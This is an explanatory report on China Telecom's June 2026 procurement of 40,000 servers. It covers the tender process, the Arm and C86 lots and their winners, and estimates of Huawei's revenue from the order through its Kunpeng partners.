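# China Telecom's 2026 server order and the move from US processors to Huawei's Kunpeng

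## How Chinese carriers buy servers, and the processors they choose between

China Telecom is one of China's three large state-owned telecommunications carriers, along with China Mobile and China Unicom. In June 2026 it published the winning candidates in a tender for 40,000 servers, with a budget ceiling of 11.55 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion), as Liu reported in *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* (2026). Of these servers, 28,000 went to companies tied to Kunpeng, the Chinese technology group Huawei's line of server processors. Huawei did not bid. The US companies Intel and AMD have long dominated the server processor market. News reports presented the order both as a victory for Huawei and as a replacement of American chips. Whether those descriptions are accurate depends partly on how a Chinese carrier buys servers and partly on the processors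 themselves.

### China Telecom and its servers

China Telecom had 439 million mobile and 201 million broadband subscribers in 2025, according to Leung's *China Telecom posts 33.2b yuan net profit, up 0.5pc*. It also rents out computing power. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports operating revenue of 260.5 billion yuan for the half-year and cloud revenue of 61.8 billion yuan, up 7.8% on a year earlier. Capital spending, from fibre to data centres, was 32.4 billion yuan over the same period. In March, Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) described a plan to cut total capital spending in 2026 while putting much more of it into computing for AI.

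Most of what a carrier does with servers has little to do with AI. Ordinary servers store subscriber records, calculate bills and check a phone's identity when it joins the network. Many network functions that once needed dedicated equipment now run as software, and China Telecom reports that it has separated its network software from the underlying hardware and built a shared pool of machines. Carriers also rent out parts of servers to cloud customers, such as companies and government offices, which install whatever they like on them. All this takes many nearly identical machines, so head office buys them in bulk.

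### From tender notice to purchase order

Chinese carriers buy servers in bulk through central procurement (集采), in which head office runs one tender for the provincial branches, usually to cover a year or two. The steps follow the industry ministry's template for carriers' central tenders of goods, *通信工程建设项目货物集中招标文件范本* (工业和信息化部, 2017). A carrier fills in the blanks and, in principle, leaves the instructions to bidders and the evaluation rules unchanged. What China Telecom published follows this pattern, though its June documents may differ from the template in detail.

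A tender begins with a notice that the carrier posts on the ministry's tendering platform and usually on its own procurement site too. The notice gives the estimated scale of the purchase, the contract period, the main technical parameters and the qualifications a bidder needs. The carrier can check those qualifications after the bids arrive or screen companies beforehand through prequalification. In October 2026, China Telecom invited companies to apply for prequalification for a purchase of optical transmission equipment, the trade site C114通信网 reported in *中国电信启动400G DWDM/OTN设备新建部分集采* (2026).

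In the notice, the carrier also sets out how it will divide the purchase. It can split the purchase into lots (标包) and pick one winner for each, or keep it whole and give several winners a percentage each. It can also combine the two methods, so that companies bid separately for each lot and the top-ranked bidders share that lot by percentages set in advance. The June 2026 order used this mixed method with two lots, and Changjiang Computing, a subsidiary of the equipment maker FiberHome, took 20% of the first, according to 证券时报's *超16亿元 烽火通信旗下长江计算中标中国电信高性能服务器集中采购项目*, a short item in the financial daily Securities Times.

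The carrier may set a price ceiling for the project or for each lot, and the evaluators must reject any bid above it. Bidders put down a deposit of up to 2% of the estimated price, capped at 800,000 yuan, a small sum for a tender worth billions. If there are fewer than three bidders, the carrier cannot open the bids and must start again. Otherwise it opens them in public at the deadline and reads the prices aloud.

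A committee of at least five people, always an odd number, then evaluates the bids. The carrier draws the outside experts at random from a specialist pool and keeps the members' names secret until the result is settled. Under one method, the lowest acceptable price wins. Under the other, the committee scores price together with technical and commercial factors, using weights that the carrier chooses but must print in the tender documents. Under either method, the committee rejects any bid that misses a requirement marked as essential. The technology news site 快科技 reported in *华为系大获全胜！中国电信4万台服务器采购完成* (2026) that Zhongke Kekong (中科可控), one of six bidders for the second lot, was rejected for this reason in June.

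The committee's ranking produces "winning candidates" (中标候选人), who have not yet won. The carrier must publish the full list within three days of receiving the committee's report and leave it up for at least three more. Rivals must raise any objections to the evaluation while the list is up. The June news stories about "winners" were based on this list. The carrier confirms the winners, in order of rank, only after this period, and sends award notices that bind both sides. The parties have 30 days to sign a contract. If a winner drops out before signing, the carrier can move to the next candidate or divide the winner's share among the others, depending on the tender documents.

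The winners sign a framework contract that fixes terms for a period, and the provincial branches then order machines as they need them. A Chinese draft regulation for government bodies, *政府采购框架协议管理办法（征求意见稿）*, defines such an arrangement as one in which the buyer first selects several suppliers for a period's needs, then awards individual contracts as needs arise. The draft does not cover carriers, but their framework contracts work in much the same way. The periods can be long. A China Telecom tender for AI equipment in November 2026 came with a contract valid until 31 December 2027, according to *和众汇富研究手记* (2026) on the investor site 中金在线.

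### Why the published figures are not purchases

The quantity in a tender notice is therefore a forecast. Head office adds up what it expects the branches to need over the contract period, and bidders use the total to set their prices. If the branches need fewer machines, or the company spends the money on something else, orders will fall below the forecast. Neither Liu nor 快科技 reports a guaranteed minimum for the June tender, so "40,000 servers" is best read as the planned size of the purchase.

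The ceiling is the highest price at which a bid stays valid, and competing bidders have good reason to bid below it. The $1.7 billion in the June headlines is this ceiling; the final price, as Liu notes, was not public. Chinese tender figures sometimes include value-added tax, which is 13% on equipment, and sometimes leave it out, so two accurate reports of the same purchase can differ by that much.

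Bid prices hold another trap. When several winners share a lot, each of them has still quoted for the whole of it. In October 2024 a subsidiary of the IT company Digital China became a winning candidate in an earlier China Telecom server tender, and the group's server brand, 神州鲲泰, published the details: a bid of 5,933,006,404.98 yuan for one lot, with a share of 11%. The business it could expect from that lot was therefore about

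5.933 billion × 0.11 ≈ 653 million yuan,

and even that assumes China Telecom pays the company's own bid price and the branches order the full estimate. Anyone who took the first number as the value of the win would overstate it ninefold. By contrast, the figure of more than 1.6 billion yuan that 证券时报 gives for Changjiang Computing's 20% in June already has the share applied, since it comes to about a fifth of the total bid value that 快科技 reports for that lot. News stories use both kinds of number and seldom mention which.

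### CPUs, accelerators and instruction sets

Every server has at least one CPU (central processing unit), the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and ordinary software. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips, perform enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. They need a CPU to start them, supply them with data and handle all other work. For example, 神州鲲泰's 2024 product list includes the R722, a general-purpose server for databases and similar work that uses Kunpeng CPUs, and the A722, a server for running AI models that combines Kunpeng CPUs with Ascend accelerators.

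China Telecom also reports "general computing" and "intelligent computing" (AI) separately in its accounts, and revenue from intelligent computing rose 95.0% in the first half of 2026. The June tender for "high-performance servers" appears to have been for general computing, despite its title. China Telecom divided the two lots by type of CPU and put its AI clusters out to tender separately in November.

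CPUs differ in their instruction set, the list of elementary commands that a processor can carry out. Programmers write in a language that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates the text into those commands, which are encoded as numbers. Each instruction set uses its own numbers. On an Intel or AMD processor, the command to add two values can be as short as two bytes, written 01 D8 in hexadecimal. A 64-bit Arm processor needs four bytes for the same addition, 0B010000, and would treat the Intel version as an unrelated command or an error.

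Intel and AMD processors use the x86 instruction set, and most server software of the past few decades was written first for x86. The main alternative is Arm, which The Next Web (2026) describes as the architecture that powers most smartphones. The British company Arm licenses it to chip designers, and Huawei's Kunpeng processors use it. C86 is a Chinese label for domestic processors that run x86 software, chiefly Hygon's, whose original design was licensed from AMD.

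The difference matters when a company moves a working system. To move a customer database from Intel servers to Arm, for example, the company needs a version of the database program compiled for Arm, because the existing one will not run there. That version already exists for an open-source database such as PostgreSQL, but a commercial database has one only if the vendor has made it. The company also needs Arm versions of the other compiled programs around the database, including the backup software, the monitoring tools and any extensions it has added. If someone sped up a critical routine by hand with x86-only instructions, an engineer has to rewrite that part.

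Some faults appear only under load. On x86, other cores see one core's writes to memory in order, but on Arm they may see them in a different order unless the program explicitly prevents it. Code that omits this safeguard can work for years on x86 and fail occasionally on Arm. So the company tests at length, copies the data across and runs both systems side by side before it switches. Queries are easier to move because they are text, which the database interprets the same way on either chip.

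A translation program can convert x86 instructions into Arm ones while the software runs, so no separate Arm version is needed. But translated software runs more slowly, which is a problem for a busy database.

The company can install its existing x86 program on a C86 server without recompiling it. It should still test the program, because it will fail if it relies on newer x86 instructions than the chip supports, and changing the operating system at the same time adds work.

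China Telecom is better placed than most buyers to make the harder move. The company reports that it has its own operating system, CTyunOS, and its own database, TeleDB, that both have passed a national security and reliability assessment, and that it already runs an "ARM cloud platform". It can rebuild its own software for ARM because it holds the source code, but its cloud customers often bring compiled x86 programs from other vendors, which they cannot rebuild. That is probably one reason the June order included C86 servers, though China Telecom has not publicly explained the split.

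### "ARM-A", "C86" and "G series"

China Telecom called its two June 2026 lots "ARM-A server (G series)" and "C86 server (G series)". Each label combines a type of processor with a requirement about where the technology comes from.

The meaning of the second element, G, is clearer. It refers to domestic production, not to an instruction set. In *电信服务器百亿集采出炉!联想、中兴、浪潮信息等入围*, written for the Chinese financial news service Cailian, Huang (2024) described the G series in that year's tender as the domestically produced series and counted 105,300 such machines in an estimated total of 156,000. Digital China, a bidder in that tender, gave the same number for the "domestic series". 快科技 reports that the tender documents of June 2026 required all the equipment to meet domestic technical specifications. In 2024, Arm servers made up 45% of the total, C86 servers 8.7% and the G series 67.5%. If all three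 percentages refer to the whole order, about one machine in seven was G series but not counted as either Arm or C86.

The G series stems from xinchuang (信创), China's programme for replacing foreign hardware and software in government bodies and state firms with domestic products. The programme covers China Telecom because it is state-owned.

"C86" has its usual meaning in the tender. Huang equates it with Hygon's x86 processors, and Liu more loosely with domestic platforms compatible with x86. The meaning of "ARM-A" is less certain. Huang lists two Chinese families of Arm processor in the 2024 tender, Kunpeng and Phytium, which comes from a separate chip designer, and the letter A may distinguish one group of Arm servers from another. A Kunpeng machine clearly qualifies, because Digital China was a candidate in the ARM-A lot in 2024 and the general-purpose server it offered in that tender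 was the Kunpeng-based R722. These readings come from reporters and a bidder, not from a definition by China Telecom.

The labels may be so indirect partly because the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's template bars carriers from requiring a particular brand, producer or place of origin in their technical specifications. A tender lot for "ARM-A" servers complies with the ban on brands, at least on paper. A demand for domestic technology is harder to reconcile with the ban on specifying origin, although national laws and regulations override the template where they conflict. The June notices used only the labels and did not disclose which processors the bidders had offered, so the link to Kunpeng has to be inferred from what is known about the winning companies.

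## The June 2026 order: quantities, prices and winners

China Telecom posted its lists of winning candidates on its procurement platform on Tuesday, 23 June 2026, as Liu reported the next day. The tender covers the carrier's expected needs for 2026 and 2027. Most of the known figures come from 快科技, whose account, published later the same day, gives the number of bidders in each lot and the total value of the winning bids. The averages in the last row below are calculated from those totals.

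| | ARM-A lot | C86 lot | Whole order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 28,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 |
| Bidders | 8 | 6 | |
| Winning candidates | 5 | 3 | |
| Value of winning bids (yuan) | about 8.161 billion | about 3.3 billion | about 11.46 billion |
| Average per server (yuan) | about 291,000 | about 275,000 | about 287,000 |

Little has been published about the machines beyond the requirement for domestic technology. 快科技 gives no processor models, memory sizes or disk configurations. The requirement applies only to this tender. About a third of the machines in the 2024 tender were outside the G series, and China Telecom could still buy other servers separately from the June order.

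Without a specification, the averages cannot show whether a Kunpeng processor costs more than a Hygon one, because a server's price depends heavily on its memory and storage. The averages do suggest that the order was for general computing, since a server with eight AI accelerators usually costs well over a million yuan.

### What the bids add up to

The value of a lot is the sum of the winners' quotes, each multiplied by the winner's share:

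value = s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + … + sₙPₙ

Here P is a company's quote for the whole lot and s is its share. Dividing 8.161 billion yuan by 28,000 servers gives an average of 291,464 yuan per server. This average is weighted by share, so it may not match any one company's bid.

证券时报 gives Changjiang Computing's share as 20%, the only share that the press has reported. To get more than 1.6 billion yuan from it, the company must have quoted a little over 8 billion yuan for the whole lot, or at least 286,000 yuan per server, which is close to the average. 快科技 therefore did not simply add up the winners' full quotes, since five quotes of that size would have come to around 40 billion yuan.

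At the exchange rate used for the $1.7 billion headline figure, an Arm server costs about $43,000 and a C86 server about $40,000. The C86 price is less precise because 快科技 rounds the lot's total to 3.3 billion yuan. If the exact total is between 3.25 and 3.35 billion yuan, a C86 server costs between 271,000 and 279,000 yuan, and an Arm server costs 4% to 8% more.

The winning bids total less than 1% below the budget ceiling of 11.55 billion yuan. One possible reason is weak price competition. Five of the eight Arm bidders and three of the six C86 bidders won part of the order, so a company with a fairly high price could still expect a share. China Telecom may also have set the ceiling close to the market price.

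Or the gap may be wider than it looks, because of tax. The bids that 神州鲲泰 published from the 2024 tender included value-added tax, so the June bids probably do too. If the ceiling also includes tax, the margin really is under 1%. If it excludes tax, the bids have to come down to the same basis:

11.46 billion ÷ 1.13 ≈ 10.14 billion yuan,

which is 12% below the ceiling. The opposite mismatch, with tax in the ceiling but not in the bids, is impossible. Adding 13% would lift the bids to about 12.95 billion yuan, and the evaluators would have had to reject at least some of them.

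If both figures include tax, China Telecom must have budgeted more for each Arm server than for each C86 server. The Arm bids take up 8.161 billion of the 11.55 billion yuan, which leaves at most 3.389 billion for the C86 lot, or about 282,000 yuan per server.

The Kunpeng share of the order also depends on how it is calculated. By number of machines, it is exactly 70%. 快科技 gives about 70.7%, which is the value of the Arm bids divided by the budget ceiling. Dividing by the value of all the winning bids instead gives about 71.2%. The Next Web's *China Telecom’s $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026) gives "roughly 71%". The differences are small only because the bids were so close to the ceiling. If every bid had been a fifth lower, 快科技's method would have given about 57% for the same 28,000 machines.

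### The companies in the Arm lot

快科技 names five winners in the Arm lot: Huakun Zhenyu (华鲲振宇) of Sichuan, Powerleader (宝德), Changjiang Computing of Wuhan, Kunlun Technology (昆仑技术) of Henan, and Baixin (百信). All five have ties to Kunpeng. The three losing bidders remain unnamed.

Changjiang's 20% comes to 5,600 servers if the provincial branches order the full amount. The other four companies would supply the remaining 22,400, worth about 6.5 billion yuan. The press has not reported their individual prices or shares.

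Changjiang's share also suggests its rank. The five winners' shares average 20%. If shares fall with rank, as they usually do in these tenders, the first-placed company must have more than 20% and the last-placed one less, so Changjiang would have come second, third or fourth. 快科技 lists it third but doesn't say that the list follows the ranking.

Liu counts six Arm winners but does not name them. The Next Web also reports six, but its account follows Liu's so closely that it is hardly separate evidence. 快科技's count of five is more credible because it names the winners and gives details, such as the number of bidders and a rejected bid, that suggest a close reading of the notices.

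The sixth company may be a mistake. Six companies bid for the C86 lot, and a reporter could have repeated that number here in error. The mistake could also come from 快科技's list of five, which ends with 等, a character that can mean "and others" or simply close a complete list. But a sixth winner would fit the reported totals equally well. The average share would then be 16.7%, and Changjiang could even have come first.

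### Lenovo and the C86 lot

The reports also differ on who won the C86 lot. Liu's list of winners includes ZTE, H3C, Inspur and Lenovo, while 快科技 names ZTE, H3C and Inspur as the only three.

Lenovo's name probably comes from a different tender. China Mobile published the candidates for a lot of x86 servers on the same Tuesday, and C114's *中国移动33亿PC服务器大单，中兴通讯夺头标！* (2026) lists them as ZTE, H3C, Inspur and Lenovo. These are the four companies in Liu's list, in the same order. The two lots were also close in size and value:

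| | China Telecom, C86 lot | China Mobile, x86 lot |
|---|---|---|
| Date of notice | 23 June 2026 | 23 June 2026 |
| Servers | 12,000 | 10,809 |
| Value (yuan) | about 3.3 billion in winning bids | 3.2 to 3.3 billion in each bid |
| Winning candidates | ZTE, H3C, Inspur | ZTE (40%), H3C (23%), Inspur (20%), Lenovo (17%) |

Lenovo's documented wins that day were all at China Mobile, though a summary of the day's notices could easily have listed them under the wrong buyer. Besides its 17% of the x86 lot, Lenovo took 30% of a public-cloud lot worth 1.08 billion yuan, according to IT之家's *中国移动 32 亿元 PC 服务器集采大单，中兴通讯、新华三、浪潮、联想中标* (2026). The two shares come to roughly 880 million yuan, close to the estimate of 884 million in C114's *中国移动PC服务器集采再开两包，开标金额43.5亿元* (2026).

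The mix-up is an inference that neither Liu nor the South China Morning Post, which published the article, has confirmed. Lenovo may also have bid for China Telecom's C86 lot and lost. The committee rejected one of the six bids and chose three winners, and 快科技 does not name the remaining two bidders.

快科技's figure of 3.3 billion yuan for the China Telecom lot fits its separate description of the whole purchase as close to 11.5 billion yuan, since the Arm total plus 3.3 billion comes to 11.46 billion. The similar China Mobile lot also had a headline number of 3.3 billion, which would otherwise raise a doubt about the figure.

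The C86 lot has three winners whose shares fall with rank, so the top-ranked company should have more than a third of it, or over 4,000 servers worth over 1.1 billion yuan. 快科技 lists ZTE first.

### No known final result

China Telecom could not have confirmed the winners before 26 June because of the period for objections. On 27 June 证券时报 still described a list of candidates, although it already counted the order towards the more than 4 billion yuan of carrier orders Changjiang had won in 2026. No July announcement of a final result has been found, nor any report of an objection or a change in the shares.

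The silence is probably routine, because the trade press tends to treat the candidate list as the outcome. On 28 July, C114's *177亿元！中国移动2026-2027年PC服务器集采落地，谁是最大赢家？* (2026) declared China Mobile's purchase complete and named the biggest winner from candidate lists alone. The five Arm companies and three C86 companies are therefore the probable winners of China Telecom's order, and there is no sign that anything changed after June.

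### Whether the Arm servers use Kunpeng

Liu and *中國電信業者伺服器採購轉向國產 華為鯤鵬生態能見度提升* (2026), from the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, both point out that the notices name no processors. The Next Web states as fact that all 28,000 Arm servers are tied to Huawei's Kunpeng platform, but this claim rests on the sellers' links to Kunpeng.

A company linked to Kunpeng may have offered a different processor, because many server makers use several. Powerleader, for example, has also sold servers with Intel chips. But the tender requires Arm processors, which excludes Intel, AMD and Hygon. Some US companies, such as Ampere, design Arm server processors, but the requirement for domestic technology should exclude those. Alibaba has an Arm server chip, the Yitian, but uses it mainly in its own cloud. Phytium is therefore the only serious alternative to Kunpeng.

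Whether a Phytium server could have qualified depends on what China Telecom means by "ARM-A". If the letter separates one domestic Arm family from another, the lot may have been open only to Kunpeng machines. The letter could also refer more broadly to Arm's "application" profile, as in Armv8-A, the version of the instruction set that runs full operating systems. Kunpeng and Phytium server processors both use that profile, so in that case either could have competed. Press coverage of the 2024 tender counted both families as Arm servers, which fits the broader reading slightly better but does not prove it.

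Even if Phytium servers were eligible, Kunpeng is much more likely to be the processor chosen. China Great Wall, the company most closely associated with Phytium, is a major shareholder and builds servers around its chips, but it is not among the five named winners. C114 estimates that Great Wall won about 69 million yuan of orders in China Mobile's 2026 tender. Four of China Telecom's five Arm winners (Huakun Zhenyu, Changjiang, Kunlun and Powerleader) together won about 7.2 billion yuan in the same tender, roughly a hundred times as much. This is only a rough guide to the two processors' relative sales, because other companies also build Phytium servers and the four may have sold China Mobile more than one type of machine.

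China Telecom's 2024 tender is a precedent too, since Digital China seems to have met the ARM-A requirement then with its Kunpeng-based R722.

Kunpeng would still be in most of the 40,000 servers if a few of the Arm machines used other processors. If a company with a 20% share of the Arm lot had offered Phytium servers, Kunpeng would be in 22,400 machines, or 56% of the order. Its share would fall below half only if more than 8,000 of the Arm servers, or about 29% of that lot, used something else, which is unlikely with five Kunpeng-linked winners.

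The headlines are probably right that most of the servers will run on Huawei's processors, but most of the money may not have gone to Huawei. The 8.161 billion yuan is the value of the partners' bids for complete servers, including memory, drives and any margin the partners keep, and Huawei's share of it is not public. The winners could settle which processors the servers use by naming the models they offered, as 神州鲲泰 did in 2024.

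## How Huawei earns from a tender it did not enter

Huawei earns money from the June order through the companies that won the Arm lot. China Telecom pays these partners for finished servers, and they pay Huawei for the processors and some of the parts around them. The partners' accounts and the typical breakdown of a server's cost give a rough range for how much of the 8.161 billion yuan in winning bids reaches Huawei.

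### What Huawei sells and what the partner adds

A partner usually starts from a mainboard, the circuit board that connects a server's processors to its memory, drives and network. Huawei solders its Kunpeng 920 processors to the board and sells the two together, whereas a server maker can buy Intel's server processors separately and plug them into a socket on the board. Huawei's board also carries a management chip, which lets technicians monitor and restart the server remotely, and firmware, the software that starts the machine before the operating system takes over.

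Huawei gives away much of the other software. It made its server operating system, openEuler, open source at the end of 2019 and handed the project to a Chinese foundation, OpenAtom, in 2021. Anyone can use it for free, and China Telecom's own CTyunOS is based on it. Huawei also offers free tools for moving software to Kunpeng, including one that searches source code for passages that work only on x86 and suggests replacements. These tools make it cheaper for customers to switch, and every customer that switches needs Kunpeng boards.

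Huawei's *2025 鲲鹏KPN伙伴优秀实践案例集* (2025), a collection of partner case studies, sums up the strategy as open hardware, open-source software, support for partners and training. The hardware is much less open than the software, because other companies can buy Kunpeng boards and build on them but cannot copy the processor, whereas anyone may copy and change openEuler's code. The case studies cover a smaller version of the same arrangement, in which Huawei sells partners Kunpeng modules to fit into their own equipment, such as network security devices and video storage. Since May 2024, more than 40 partners have joined that scheme and released over 50 products, with Huawei's help in development, sales, training and marketing.

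For a full-size server, the partner adds the case, power supplies, fans, memory, drives and network cards. It assembles and tests the machine, has it certified, and sells it under its own name. In a tender, the partner also submits the bid and pays the deposit.

Suppose a provincial branch of China Telecom then orders 100 servers from Changjiang Computing. Changjiang buys 100 mainboards from Huawei or a distributor, buys the other parts elsewhere, builds the servers and ships them. The branch checks the delivery and pays Changjiang the price in the framework contract. If a board fails two years later, the branch turns to Changjiang, which has to repair or replace it and can then try to recover the cost from Huawei. Huawei's supply contracts with its partners are private, so this example follows normal practice in the server trade, and the details of the June order may differ.

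Most of the price risk falls on the partner. It quotes a price for a contract that runs into 2027, with no known minimum quantity, and buys many of the parts later. A partner might spend 91 yuan on every 100 yuan of sales, with memory making up 30% of that cost. If memory prices rose 20%, the partner's costs would rise by about 5.5 yuan, which would wipe out more than half of its margin unless the contract let it raise its price. Huawei would still receive its usual price for the board. Huawei's risk is that partners order fewer boards than it has already had manufactured.

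### From Huawei's own servers to its partners' servers

At first, Huawei sold complete Kunpeng servers of its own, called TaiShan, which it launched alongside the Kunpeng 920 chip in January 2019. This made Huawei a competitor of the companies it needed to adopt the chip, and few server makers want to buy their most important part from a rival.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying it with US technology without a licence. Huawei announced its partner policy that September, at its annual conference in Shanghai. Ken Hu, the deputy chairman, said Huawei would offer the processors to customers through its cloud service and to partners as part of larger components, rather than sell them on their own. The company promised to supply partners with mainboards and said it could stop selling complete TaiShan servers once partners were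 ready. It also pledged $1.5 billion over five years to attract software developers.

Over the next two years, partners, many of them with money from a province or city, brought out Kunpeng servers under their own brands. The local governments got factories, tax revenue and local suppliers for their own offices. Huawei got assembly capacity it did not have to pay for, and sellers with good connections to nearby state buyers.

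Huawei still sells some complete machines. In 2025 it launched a Kunpeng supernode, in which several servers share their memory and work as one large machine. But partners sell these too. IT168's *宝德计算鲲鹏超节点规模化商用落地* (November 2026), a promotional article on a Chinese technology site, reported that Powerleader had won an order from the online retailer JD.com for Kunpeng supernodes worth more than 700 million yuan. According to IT168, Huawei has opened both the mainboards and the protocol that connects the servers.

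Huawei's x86 servers needed Intel processors, which Intel could sell to Huawei only under a US licence. In September 2021 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the x86 business had run into difficulties because Huawei was on the US Entity List, and that Huawei was talking to investors. Two months later Huawei transferred the business, under the name xFusion (超聚变), to a company backed by the government of Henan province. Huawei has no obvious income from the Intel servers xFusion sells today, because it never made their processors. With Kunpeng, Huawei handed much of the server-building to other companies but kept the processor, which every Kunpeng server needs.

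Huawei said its Kunpeng policy was meant to build a larger market by not competing with its partners. This is plausible, and Intel reached a similar position when it passed its small server-building business to the Taiwanese company MiTAC in 2023. Outsiders often cite sanctions as another motive, because a partner that is not on the US list can buy foreign memory and drives more easily than Huawei can. The timing fits, but not every partner has this advantage, since the US also listed the FiberHome group, which includes Changjiang, in 2020. Sanctions are a much better explanation for the sale of xFusion than for the Kunpeng policy, which would have made commercial sense without them.

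### The five winners of the Arm lot

The winners range from a subsidiary of a central state company to firms with little public financial information. Powerleader is the best documented because a listed IT services company, Huibo Yuntong (慧博云通), is trying to buy it.

Huibo Yuntong's *Announcement on the Revision of the Draft Report* (2026) describes a plan to acquire 65.47% of Powerleader by issuing new shares to 57 sellers. The only seller it names is Leshan High-tech Investment Development (Group), an investment company of the high-tech zone in Leshan, Sichuan. The price is 2.946 billion yuan, which values the whole company at about 4.5 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *慧博云通回复审核意见落实函，拟29.46亿元收购宝德计算65.47%股份* (2026), a short financial news item. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange's review committee will consider the deal on 8 December 2026, according to 中金在线's *慧博云通：重组事项将于12月8日上会* (2026).

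Powerleader's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 10.841 billion yuan, up 112% from a year earlier, according to 金融界. Its net profit excluding one-off items was 323 million yuan, or 3.0% of revenue, after a loss in the same period of 2025. Control of the company changed in October 2025, and the former controlling shareholder has since sold its entire stake. If Powerleader supplies a fifth of China Telecom's Arm lot, the order would bring in about 1.44 billion yuan before tax, or 13% of its revenue for those nine months. Besides JD.com, Powerleader's large customers include China Mobile, which awarded at least one of the two contracts reported in 证券时报's *宝德计算：斩获中国移动超节点等两大集采项目 合计17亿元*.

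The exchange asked Huibo Yuntong about the risk of buying core components from abroad, which suggests that Powerleader still relies on foreign parts for some of its products. It also asked why some of Powerleader's customers are also its suppliers. If a company buys parts from a firm, assembles them and sells the server back to the same firm, an auditor may ask whether it has really sold a server or only earned an assembly fee. Huibo Yuntong replied that the purchases and sales were genuine business and that Powerleader was right to record the full price of each machine as revenue. 金融界 does not name the customers, so its report is not evidence that Huawei is one of them. Even so, most of a server maker's revenue goes to its suppliers.

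Changjiang Computing has the strongest parent, FiberHome, which makes optical communications equipment. FiberHome grew out of a state research institute in Wuhan, and the central government controls it through a state-owned group. Its market value passed 100 billion yuan on 16 June 2026, a week before China Telecom published the candidates, according to another 证券时报 item. FiberHome therefore has a large business that does not depend on Kunpeng. Changjiang itself may depend heavily on Kunpeng, but its purchases from Huawei are not public.

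Kunlun Technology is based in Henan and linked to xFusion, which applied in May 2026 to list its shares in Shenzhen. Henan's state assets regulator ultimately controls xFusion through a company with a 31.38% stake, according to 王's *超聚变递交创业板IPO招股书 拟募资80亿元投向算力领域* (2026), an account of the prospectus in a Chinese financial newspaper. Several of xFusion's senior managers and key engineers came from Huawei. xFusion also took over the copyright to three Huawei programs, one of them management software with the Kunlun name. The prospectus cites a ranking by the research firm IDC that puts xFusion first in China by sales of domestic-technology servers, so it has moved well beyond the Intel machines it started with. 王 does not mention Kunlun Technology, and its revenue and exact relationship to xFusion remain unclear.

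xFusion's revenue rose from 25.1 billion yuan in 2023 to 58.2 billion in 2025, and its net profit doubled to 1.03 billion. Its shareholders include 中移资本, China Mobile's investment arm, and 电信投资, which appears to be China Telecom's. If so, China Telecom's group has a financial interest in a company linked to one of the bidders. 王 does not give the size of the stake, and nothing suggests that it influenced the award.

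Huakun Zhenyu is based in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan. An investment company of the city's high-tech zone was one of its main shareholders in 2023, when a listed affiliate proposed to buy 70% of the firm. The ownership may have changed since. Baixin is based in Taiyuan, the capital of Shanxi. The reports on the June tender don't include either company's revenue or owners, so any estimate of how much they depend on Huawei is a guess. Both built their business around domestic servers and probably have less other business to rely on than FiberHome does.

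### How much of the 8.161 billion yuan could reach Huawei

None of the five has disclosed how much it pays Huawei for a server. It is still possible to work down from the value of the bids in three steps. The first removes value-added tax, which the bids probably include. The next takes off the partner's gross margin, the part of its revenue left after the direct cost of the goods. What remains is the partner's cost, and some fraction of that goes to Huawei:

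Huawei's revenue = V ÷ (1 + t) × (1 − m) × h

V is the value of the bids, t is the tax rate of 13%, m is the partner's gross margin, and h is the fraction of its costs that the partner pays to Huawei. Excluding tax, the lot is worth about 7.22 billion yuan.

xFusion's accounts offer the best available guide to the margin. Its gross margin fell from 14.27% in 2023 to 10.04% in 2024 and 8.58% in 2025. The company told investors that it was selling more to internet firms, which buy in bulk and bargain hard. These figures cover all of xFusion's products, and AI servers brought in slightly more than half of its server revenue in 2025. A carrier order for domestic machines may be more profitable, so the 2023 margin could be closer to the truth. Powerleader's 3.0% net profit is not directly comparable, because it also reflects research, sales staff and interest, but it fits a business with thin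 margins.

The fraction h is much harder to estimate. In a server with a lot of memory and many drives, the processors and mainboard might make up 30% of the cost. Huawei also makes solid-state drives and network cards, and a partner that also bought those could pay Huawei about 70% of the cost. Both percentages are assumptions chosen to cover the plausible cases. The table shows the result in billions of yuan before tax.

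| Huawei's share of the partner's costs | If the gross margin is 14.27% | If the gross margin is 8.58% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| 50% | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| 70% | 4.33 | 4.62 |
| 100% (upper limit) | 6.19 | 6.60 |

Huawei's revenue from the order would therefore be between 1.9 and 4.6 billion yuan, or 66,000 to 165,000 yuan per server. The partner's margin has little effect on this estimate, but changing h by ten percentage points moves it by more than 600 million yuan. If the bids exclude tax, all the amounts in the table rise by 13%, but Huawei's share of the order stays the same.

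The claim that the order went "mostly to Huawei" is probably false if it refers to money. All 40,000 servers are worth about 10.14 billion yuan before tax. By the same calculation, for Huawei to receive more than half of that, at least 77% of the Arm partners' costs, or 82% at the higher margin, would have to be payments to Huawei. This is possible only if Huawei supplies much more than the processors and mainboards.

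All this assumes that the branches order the full 28,000 machines and that every one has a Kunpeng processor. It also covers only revenue, and Huawei's profit on each board is unknown. Huawei could also earn money from a stake in a partner, but the coverage of the tender reports none. The Next Web mentions Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, only as a backer of chip companies.

The sums are small for Huawei. Even 4.6 billion yuan over two years would be 2.3 billion a year, less than 0.3% of Huawei's 2024 revenue of roughly 862 billion yuan. The order is probably more valuable to Huawei because it supports large, steady chip production and gives software companies a reason to support Kunpeng.

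### Whether the arrangement hides Huawei's share

Liu writes that such arrangements have let Huawei "quietly" take a large share of government purchasing without appearing on the supplier list. The Next Web goes further, calling the deal "the template". On this reading, the arrangements are largely meant to keep Huawei's name off the list.

The list leaves Huawei out, so anyone who added up the carriers' June purchases by supplier would record nothing for Huawei. To correct the total, a researcher would need to know the processor model in each bid and the price the partner paid for it, and neither is public.

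But Huawei has been open about its role. It announced the partner policy at a public conference and publishes brochures about its partners, who advertise their Kunpeng servers by name. The day after China Telecom posted the lists, 快科技 ran a headline that declared a total victory for the "Huawei camp" (华为系). Chinese buyers and investors know whose processors these companies sell. A list of winning bidders would not show Intel either if Dell or Lenovo won a contract with Intel servers. The amount Huawei receives is not public, but that is true of most component suppliers.

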